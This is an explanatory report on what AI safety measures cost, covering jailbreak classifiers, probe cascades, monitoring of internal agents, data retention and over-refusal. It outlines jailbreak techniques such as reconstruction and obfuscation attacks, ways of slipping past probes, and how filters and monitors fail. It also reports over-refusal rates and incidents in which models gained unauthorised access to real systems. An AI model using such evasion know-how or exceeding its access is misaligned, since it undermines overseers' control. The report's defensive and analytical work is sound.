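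Anthropic has tried to replace part of this labour with software. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would at least match the combined efforts of all its bounty participants, who number in the hundreds. The company was only moderately confident of success and set a deadline of January 2027. It completed the work on 6 October 2026, after building an automated system and comparing it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

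With such a system, the company pays once to build the software, and then each round of testing needs computing and some staff time instead of hundreds of outside experts. This makes repeated testing cheaper, which matters most to a developer that releases models often. The goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, where a tester can tell fairly clearly whether an attack has worked. It may be harder to automate the search for vaguer problems, such as a model that gives subtly bad advice.

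### Security

A developer has to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from theft, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. It also has to keep its own models from doing damage while they work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes both under its blocking measures, along with sandboxes (closed environments where a model can act without reaching other systems), reviews of code changes, and classifiers that can stop an agent's action. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that the real-time system blocked about one in 47,000 of them. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions in a month.

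There is no comparable figure for the cost of protecting model weights. Companies would do much of this anyway, because the weights are valuable to competitors and every large technology company guards its systems against intruders. The safety cost is only the cost of the extra protection a company adds because a stolen or misbehaving model could harm other people. That cost grows with the model's capability, as in OpenAI's stricter rules for its work on Astra. It probably also grows with the number of data centres and employees with access to the weights, so a company that expands quickly has more to protect even if its models stay the same.

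### Outside assessors

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

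Six people's salaries, whoever pays them, are trivial for a company with Anthropic's budget. Its larger costs as host are probably the time its researchers spend on explanations and the risk that its secrets reach competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how seriously Anthropic takes that risk. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

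Someone at Anthropic had to read the draft with that in mind and agree on the wording with METR, which found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. This work grows with the number of assessors, the breadth of their questions and the value of the secrets they see, not with the number of customers Anthropic has. A company with few secrets to keep from its rivals would need fewer redactions, but answering six outsiders' questions would take up a much larger share of a small staff's time.

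### Releases, capability and choice

Few of these costs stay fixed for long, because developers pay for alignment training and tests with each release and have been releasing models faster. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). At that pace, a company would release about 30 models a year. If testing each one cost $2 million, it would spend about $60 million a year on tests, compared with $4 million for a company that releases two.

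Frequent releases also make assessments overlap. If a full assessment takes six weeks and a company releases four models in seven weeks, it has three or four assessments in progress at any time. It must either shorten the assessments or employ several teams, while a slower company needs only one.

Real costs rise less steeply than this, because related models can share much of the work. Testers can reuse tasks and software, and a smaller version of a model that has already passed may need only a few checks. A developer can also assess several models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers more than one, including models the company had not released. If a developer writes one report per period, however many models it covers, part of the per-release cost becomes fixed. However, a model with an unusual problem may then get less attention than it would have had alone.

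Each round costs more as models become more capable. The August report includes new thresholds for the dangers of automating AI research and developing novel biological and chemical weapons. When a threshold changes, the company has to work out what evidence would show that a model is still below it. If a model passes every task in an old test, that test can no longer measure the limits of its abilities, and someone has to write a harder one.

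Leike considered whether this repetition might end. Every generation of AI may need a similar amount of new alignment work, or researchers may find a method that keeps working however capable the models become. Finding such a method would be a one-time cost. He argued that the cost per model would then hardly matter, and the important question would be whether humanity could raise enough money to find the method before it was too late. Nobody has such a method yet, so companies are paying for new alignment work repeatedly.

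Developers also increase their safety budgets by choice. According to You, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending roughly quadruples each year. If safety research kept the same share of a research budget growing at that rate, its computing would also quadruple every year. If its computing stayed constant instead, a 6% share would fall to 1.5% after one year and to less than 0.1% after three. Real budgets probably lie between these extremes. The difference between chosen and necessary spending matters for competition because a rival can match a rich company's safety standards by spending only what the work requires, which may be much less than the rich company spends.

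### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Many people understood this as a fifth of the company's computing power. Kahn reports that the team never had a clear rule for calculating the 20%. According to one of Kahn's sources, it could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

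The team did not get close to 20% under any of the more generous readings. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it received far less than that through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which was reassessed every quarter. The team could request extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

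Most of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said it had existed from the start. In either case, how much computing the team got depended on its standing inside the company. Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for chips, and the team had no one to replace him when he stopped taking part. Some of its more ambitious projects never went ahead because it lacked computing.

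Other teams at OpenAI also worked on safety, so the 1–2% leaves out part of what the company spent on it. The figure also doesn't show that OpenAI did less than Anthropic, because Anthropic's 6% covers all its safety research, is from a different year, and is a share of research computing only.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have shrunk as a share of the company's computing. It covered only computing "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would not have grown with later purchases. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing that year and gave the team 20 of them every year, which is the most generous of the three readings. If its computing then tripled annually, in line with You's estimate of the growth in its computing spending, the team's 20 units would have been 6.7% of the total in 2024, 2.2% in 2025 and 0.7% in 2026.

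## Which safety costs grow with use, and how large are they?

Running filters on each request and answer is the main safety cost that grows with use. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that its filters added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, and OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning in some launches. Other burdens grow with use but don't add to the computing bill. For example, filters refuse some harmless requests, and some customers can't accept the rules that a safeguard requires.

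### What happens to a request

A classifier called an input filter first reads the request, usually along with the earlier conversation, and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise the main model reads the same text and writes an answer one token at a time. An output filter reads the answer and can stop it.

Two models therefore read every input, and the output filter reads every token that the main model writes. Reading a token costs much less than writing one, because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to write its own one after another. So a filter that only gives a score costs far less than one that writes out its reasoning first.

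If the main model starts only after the input filter finishes, the user waits for both. A developer can instead run them at the same time and hold back the answer until the filter finishes. This removes most of the extra delay but wastes the main model's work on any request that the filter blocks.

An output filter can make users wait longer. If the filter must see the complete answer before judging it, the user sees nothing until the main model has finished, which would take 12 seconds for a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second. A filter that gives a new score after each token instead lets the user read the answer as the model writes it.

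Developers publish less about the delay that safety checks add than about the computing they use. A delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters to someone chatting with a model, but an agent that waits that long before each of 500 actions takes 100 seconds longer to finish.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. Someone without training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works only once would be much less useful.

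The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the filters should allow or block. A language model used the list to write example requests and answers. Software then translated and paraphrased these examples and added known jailbreaks to them, and the researchers used the results to train an input filter and an output filter. Developing the filters is a one-time cost for each version. Running them is a per-unit cost, and the output filter gives a score after each token.

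Anthropic tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the estimate could be off by a third or more in either direction. None found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic paid $95,000 in total for partial successes and survey responses.

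The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have sold it. For the next version, the researchers used a smaller model for the filters, wrote a longer list of harmless topics and adjusted the thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

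The improved filters, which account for the extra 23.7%, make an attack much harder but not impossible. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past them on eight questions about chemical weapons. By the company's count, 339 people got past at least one question, and together they spent about 3,700 hours. Four got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

A developer can also choose how much to spend. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms, so a company can get stronger protection by accepting a higher overhead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has since made such filters cheaper.

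### Where the 23.7% comes from

The 23.7% is an estimate based on prices rather than a measurement of chips in use. Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and applied the prices Anthropic charges its customers.

At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the main model, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The filters were versions of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which cost 80 cents per million input tokens. At these prices, an average exchange costs 6.7 cents for the main model and 1.6 cents for the filters, an overhead of 23.8%, which is almost exactly the published figure. If the filters had been as large as the main model, as they were in the prototype, the overhead would be about 89% by the same calculation.

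The input filter accounts for 97% of the filtering cost, because the average input was about 30 times as long as the answer. The output filter accounts for only 3% by this count, but it further reduces the share of attacks that succeed. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the attacks on the prototype, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding an input filter reduced this to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%.

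The overhead also depends on how customers use the model. A token the main model writes costs five times as much as one it reads, while the filters only read. Filtering therefore adds a smaller percentage to the main model's cost when answers are long, as these examples at the same prices show.

| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Filter overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a very long document | 100,000 | 500 | 26% |
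| Average exchange in Anthropic's sample | 19,323 | 607 | 24% |
| Short text to rewrite | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Brief question with a long answer | 200 | 2,000 | 6% |

The method has some weaknesses. Prices include a profit margin, so their ratio matches the ratio of computing costs only if Anthropic earns a similar margin on both models. The researchers also assumed the company would run the filters efficiently. People now use models for different work than in early 2025, so the average request has probably changed.

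An overhead of 23.7% is a share of the cost of running the model without filters, not of revenue. If that cost is half of a developer's revenue, the filters take about 12% of revenue. A developer that charges high prices relative to its computing costs spends a smaller share of its revenue on the same filters.

### OpenAI's 16%

For difficult cases, OpenAI uses a more expensive filter called Safety Reasoner. This model reads a written safety policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. Staff can change the policy without retraining the model, so the company can respond faster to new kinds of misuse. In some launches, this reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

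OpenAI's figure is a share of total computing, while Anthropic's is an addition to the computing used by the model alone. If safety reasoning takes 16 of every 100 units of computing, it adds 19% to the 84 units used for everything else. In general, a share s of the total equals an overhead of s / (1 − s), so Anthropic's 23.7% overhead is 19.2% of the total.

| | Share of total computing | Overhead on the rest |
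|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, highest figure | 16% | 19% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 estimate | 19.2% | 23.7% |

The two figures are surprisingly close, but they measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the top of a range, and the share presumably falls after launch, because the company often starts with strict policies and a lot of computing power, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are. The figure covers only safety reasoning, not OpenAI's smaller classifiers, and the company also uses the Safety Reasoner for images and for its video generator, Sora 2. Anthropic's estimate covers only text about chemical weapons. Early filters seem to have added about a fifth to the cost of serving a model when developers used them heavily.

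OpenAI limits the cost by sending only some content to the Safety Reasoner. In biology and self-harm, for example, small, fast classifiers first pick out the content that might need checking. In some cases the Safety Reasoner runs asynchronously, so the user receives the answer before the check finishes and OpenAI steps in afterwards if necessary. The user doesn't have to wait, but may already have read something harmful by then.

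Even this much computing doesn't make a filter reliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to judge each item correctly under several policies at once. The Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2% of the items, and GPT-5, OpenAI's main reasoning model at the time, did so for 43.2%. The report also says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy.

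The main model also does some safety computation itself. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to reason about its safety policies before they answer. If a model writes 100 tokens about policy in a response that would otherwise take 2,000, its output grows by 5%. Neither company's overhead figure includes these extra tokens.

### Refused and redirected requests

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals is about 19 conversations in Anthropic's sample of 5,000. That is too few to be statistically significant, so the true increase might be close to zero or about twice as large. If the 0.38-point estimate is right, a service with 10 million conversations a day would refuse 38,000 more each day. Most of those refusals would probably be mistakes, because very few people ask about chemical weapons, though some might be correct.

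The mistakes affect some customers more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher may run into the filter often while most customers never do. Covering more subjects also causes more mistakes. The improved method wrongly flagged about 1.74% of Claude.ai's traffic when it was applied to biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as well as chemical ones.

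Over-refusal could be worse for agents, because one refusal can stop a long task. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.38% of an agent's steps at random, about 32% of tasks with 100 steps would hit at least one block. Real blocks cluster in sensitive subjects, so most tasks would hit none, but a company that does security testing or drug research might hit so many that it finds the agent useless.

A developer can soften this by sending a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic did this with some requests when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). The customer still gets an answer, and the weaker model presumably costs less to run. The drawback is the lower quality of the answer, which matters most to customers who pay for the stronger model's skill in a sensitive field.

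### Data retention

Some misuse is invisible in a single request. An attacker can split a cyberattack into many harmless-looking tasks and spread them over several accounts. To catch this, a developer has to keep records for a while and compare them. Anthropic therefore introduced a rule with Fable 5 to keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Before that, Anthropic did not store some business customers' data, under an arrangement called zero data retention.

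Storage itself is cheap. An average exchange in Anthropic's 2025 sample would take up about 80 kilobytes as plain text, so a billion of them would need 80 terabytes. At a typical price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $1,600 a month. Running the model for those exchanges would cost $67 million at the 2025 prices. Backups, encryption and the computing needed to search the records also cost money, but they would have to cost thousands of times as much as the storage to be significant next to the cost of running the model.

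The rule was expensive because some customers couldn't accept it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a bank or hospital that lets another company hold its data may have to tell its own customers, change contracts and arrange audits. Many businesses must also follow rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. They did not want Anthropic's staff reading this information, even to check for misuse.

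Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement within three months. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that it did so after businesses pushed back and after OpenAI had adopted zero data retention. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* treats retention and price as the two big issues the company had to address.

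Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems still look for signs of serious misuse over time, but they report their findings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. This suits cases where the customer wants to catch the person misusing the system, such as someone using a stolen password. It would work less well if the customer were the one misusing it, though Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic.

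Anthropic spent months building the new system with more than 100 customers. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations could use the Fable models for internal work with zero data retention. Anthropic temporarily gave up monitoring across these organisations' requests. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that by 23 November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

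Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many sales it lost because of the original rule. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considers this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and lists the retention rule as one possible reason, along with unpopular models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. Public figures aren't enough to separate these causes, but a loss of even 1% of that quarter's revenue would be about $170 million, far more than any plausible storage bill.

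Growth doesn't shrink this cost as a share of revenue. If one business in 50 refuses to buy because of a retention rule, a developer loses about 2% of its potential business sales whether it has a thousand customers or a million. The loss therefore grows with sales as a per-unit cost would, although the developer never pays a bill for it. The new system also moves some ordinary costs to customers who keep their own records. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but these customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers and pay staff to check the reports, so their total cost rises slightly.

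### Identity checks and human review

A developer can check a customer's identity once, so the cost of these checks grows with the number of customers rather than the number of requests. Small customers are therefore the most expensive to check relative to what they pay, and free users pay nothing towards their checks.

Not having these checks can be worse. According to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, Fable 5 went off the market entirely after a US export-control order restricted access by non-US nationals. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities can't block just the people covered by such an order, so it has to stop serving everyone or risk breaking the order. Fable 5 later returned to general sale.

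Human review grows with the number of conversations filters flag. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, its filters flag one in 10,000 for a person to read, and each review takes five minutes. That is about 83 hours of work a day, or ten to eleven people on eight-hour shifts. With ten times as many conversations, the service would need over a hundred people. Better filters can reduce false alarms, but a developer that covers more kinds of misuse will have more to review.

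### Capability lost in safety training

Safety training happens once per release, but any ability that a model loses in training affects every answer it gives. Early research suggested that large models lose little. Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that a safety prompt hurt only the smaller models they tested. Bai, Jones and colleagues then tested full alignment training on models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). After training, the small models did worse on a wide range of tests. The two largest did better than before when given no examples, and as well as before when given a few.

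The question arose again with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests after the models had learned to reason. The models became safer but scored worse on reasoning tests. Training on short, direct refusals made them safest but reduced their reasoning ability the most. Training on examples that included some reasoning reduced it less but left the models more willing to help with harmful requests.

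Later work found that much of this loss is avoidable. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Safety scores improved by 40% on average, while reasoning scores fell by 1.1%. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original model unchanged. The models became about as safe as they do with full training, and lost little or no reasoning ability.

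These experiments used open models much smaller than those frontier developers sell, so the figures may not carry over. OpenAI says that training its reasoning models on its safety policies made them safer than earlier models even as their capabilities increased. That is encouraging but doesn't measure the tax, because capabilities might have increased even more without the safety training. Only a developer can compare a frontier model with an otherwise identical one that had no safety training, and developers rarely publish that comparison.

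On the available evidence, lost capability is probably now a smaller cost than filtering, at least for developers that choose their training data carefully. But even a 1% loss could matter in programming, where customers readily switch to a better model.

### Monitoring a developer's own agents

Developers also monitor the models they use internally, and this cost grows with the amount of research rather than the number of customers. Anthropic's agents made a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家, or about 370 per second. A billion checks would cost $100,000 a month at a hundredth of a cent each, which is trivial for Anthropic, but $10 million at one cent each.

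People could not read all 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, because at 15 minutes each that would take 25,000 hours, or 625 full-time staff. Staff instead review about 50 a week, which is little more than one full-time job if each takes an hour. Using software to choose those 50 saves labor, but a serious case could go unread if it chooses the wrong ones.

False alarms are a burden here too, because a block interrupts an agent's work. At Anthropic's rate of one block in 47,000 decisions, an agent making 1,000 decisions per task would be blocked in about 2% of its tasks. That seems tolerable, though the rate doesn't distinguish mistaken blocks from correct ones.

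Internal monitoring can expand suddenly after an accident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company responded by extending its offline monitoring, which reads records of what agents have done, to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The company also paused the riskier environments in which unreleased models learn by trial and error, and spent several weeks building a classifier to monitor them. The researchers had to design this classifier so that training would not teach the model to evade it. Most of the training has since resumed, but some environments had to wait for staff to review them by hand.

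Developers are using agents for more of their research, so the cost of monitoring those agents can grow without any new customers. If Anthropic's agents doubled their activity while its sales stayed the same, the computing needed to monitor them would roughly double, and so would its cost as a share of revenue.

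## Can a per-unit cost be turned into a fixed one?

A developer can often pay once for engineering that makes every later check cheaper. Anthropic has done this with its classifiers. The first version added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, and the version that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 adds about 1%. But the company has to repeat some of the engineering for each new model and each new kind of misuse. The engineering pays for itself much faster at a company with many customers.

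### Reading the request and the answer together

Anthropic first had to make its filters harder to fool, which made them more expensive. The original design used one filter for requests and another for answers, and attackers exploited this separation. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, for example by scattering them through a long computer program, and asks the model to put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker tells the model to disguise its answer, perhaps by referring to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. A filter that checks only the answer can easily miss the real subject.

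These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's larger models. Its score on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. The researchers were worried by this difference because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

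Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer as the model writes it, so it can judge each part of the answer in context. Testers looked for serious flaws, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the original pair of filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, though two flaws are too few for a precise comparison. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run because a larger model was reading the answers.

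### Checking most exchanges cheaply

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to read all of them with an expensive classifier. In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. The average cost of checking an exchange is then

cost = c1 + f·c2

where c1 is the cost of the cheap first stage, f is the share of exchanges it escalates, and c2 is the cost of the expensive second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used this formula in 2025. They counted only harmless exchanges in f, since harmful ones make up a negligible part of real traffic.

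The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying customers, because an alarm sends the exchange to the expensive classifier rather than causing a refusal. In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of this, so even with no escalation, the cost would have dropped only to 0.33. To save a lot more, Anthropic needed a much cheaper first classifier.

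This cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, which had already cut the cost of the expensive classifier to about a third. Testers found serious flaws at almost the same rate as before. However, a cascade gives attackers a new target, because an exchange that fools the cheap classifier never reaches the expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

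### Reusing the model's own computations

As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, which carry information about what the text means. The model uses them to choose its next token and then normally discards them. A probe converts these activations into a score for how harmful the exchange seems. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates the score from a weighted sum. Because a probe uses the main model's activations, it doesn't have to process the text from scratch as a separate classifier does.

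For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of reusing the main model's computations to detect questions about biological weapons. Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. The researchers also retrained a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier, so that the two shared all the earlier layers. This slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size, and added roughly 4% to computing instead of 25%. The 4% is illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. The researchers also warned that nobody had yet tested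 these methods against attackers trying to fool them.

A probe for live conversations is harder to train because it has to give a score before the answer is complete. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but much of a harmful exchange may be harmless. If training treated every token in it as harmful, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings. Anthropic's training method therefore gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. When the researchers left out both steps, more attacks got through.

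The system from January 2026 puts a probe in front of a separate classifier. The probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them. For those, the final score combines the probe's score (55% weight) with the classifier's (45%), because the two tend to make different mistakes and catch more attacks together than either does alone. Since the probe uses almost no compute, c1 nearly disappears from the formula. The cost is then about 0.055 units per exchange instead of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report over the first cascade.

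Google DeepMind had similar results with a different kind of misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. When a probe was unsure, it passed the request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every request. It also made slightly fewer errors, but the uncertainty is large, so it is safer to say that it did about as well. Google has since added probes that detect such requests to Gemini.

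Google's researchers also found a way to reduce the one-time cost. A standard probe trained on short requests missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. Training on long requests solved this but cost 22 times as much. They then designed a probe that scores short stretches of text separately and keeps the highest score, so that a long harmless passage can't dilute a short harmful one. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, even though they trained it only on short requests.

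### Why the 40-fold saving doesn't match the fall to 1%

Anthropic tested its new system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it scored conversations without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system, with rewards of up to $35,000. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

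Cunningham and colleagues describe the new system as about 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, which cost 50% more than the original pair of filters. The fall in overhead from 23.7% to 1% is a smaller, 24-fold saving because it is measured from the original pair.

The paper gives each system's cost relative to that pair. If the original pair adds 23.7%, the overheads of the others follow by multiplication.

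| System | Cost relative to original pair | Implied overhead | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of filters | 100% | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 35.6% | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The new system's overhead is therefore 1/43 of the exchange classifier's and 1/29 of the original pair's. Its 0.8% overhead is consistent with the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's summary of the research, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

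The match may be partly luck, though, because Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0 and the 23.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model. The same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. On a model five times as expensive, for example, the original filters would add less than 5% without any new engineering.

Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, for which it reported 0.38% in 2025. But when the researchers measured a version of the original pair for the new paper, it refused 0.073% of requests. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the new system refuses slightly more requests than the two systems before it. Most of the improvement since the original pair has been in cost and resistance to attack.

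### When the engineering pays for itself

*Doomed from the Start* (2026), a paper on using probes to stop AI agents early when they are about to fail, gives a rule for when a probe is worth building. The one-time cost divided by the net saving per task is the number of tasks needed to break even. If running the probe costs as much as it saves, the developer never recovers the one-time cost.

The same rule works for safety filters. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on engineering that cuts its overhead from 23.7% to 1%. It then saves 22.7 cents on every dollar it spends on serving, so it breaks even after

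$20 million / (0.237 − 0.01) = $88 million

of serving cost. How long that takes depends on the size of the developer.

| Serving cost per year | Saving per year | Time to recover $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.3 million | Nearly 9 years |
| $100 million | $23 million | About 11 months |
| $1 billion | $227 million | About a month |
| $10 billion | $2.3 billion | About 3 days |

Anthropic hasn't published its engineering costs, so the $20 million is an assumption, but it seems to be the right order of magnitude. The paper has 29 authors, and if each had worked on the project for eight months at a cost of $1 million a year, the total would be about $19 million.

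For a developer that spends $10 million a year on serving, the investment isn't worthwhile, because the filters will be out of date long before nine years have passed. It will probably keep paying 23.7%, use weaker filters, or use none. Its largest rivals will pay about 1%. Size therefore lowers a developer's per-unit costs as well as spreading its fixed costs.

A small developer could still do only the part of the engineering that saves the most. By the estimates above, the first cascade alone would reduce the overhead from 23.7% to 6.6%. If that took $2 million of the $20 million, it would pay for itself after about $12 million of serving cost. The other $18 million would reduce the overhead by less than six more percentage points, and would pay for itself only after more than $300 million of serving cost. The early savings may be even easier to get, because some of them came from newer,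 more efficient models, which small developers can use too.

### Why some of the cost keeps coming back

The engineering covers only certain kinds of misuse. Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's published probes screen for cyberattacks, and only in requests. Each new kind of misuse needs its own policy, training examples and tests, which are one-time costs.

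Wider coverage also raises the per-unit cost. An extra probe uses very little computing, but it will escalate some harmless exchanges to the expensive classifier. If a developer covered ten subjects and each probe escalated a different 5.5% of traffic, the classifier would run on 55% of all exchanges, and the overhead would rise from 1% to about 10%. The probes would often flag the same exchanges, so the real increase would be smaller, but the overhead stays low only if the probes escalate a small share of traffic.

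A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer needs a new one for each new model. The computing is cheap once the training examples exist. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the company Reflection AI trained on 2.1 billion tokens of conversation. At $3 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charged for input in early 2025, running that text through a new model would cost about $6,300.

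New tests and new examples of attacks cost much more. If they cost $2 million per model and a developer releases six models a year, this upkeep comes to $12 million a year and is worthwhile only if the developer spends more than $53 million a year on serving. The filters would then have become mainly a per-release cost.

Attackers also keep adapting. When Google's researchers had an AI model rewrite harmful requests as stories, the probe they chose for further study missed 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the more expensive method, missed 21%, which is better but still far from reliable. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic's results are stronger, since people spent many hours trying to beat its system, but its original filters had also looked strong before attackers found the gap between them.

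Even a probe has a small running cost. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that copying the activations out of a small open model slowed it by only 0.067% when it handled eight requests at once. That figure excludes the probe itself and the staff who respond to its alarms. Reflection AI measured a complete system, with a large model running on four graphics processors (GPUs). When the probe shared one of the GPUs, the model produced 4.8% less text with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

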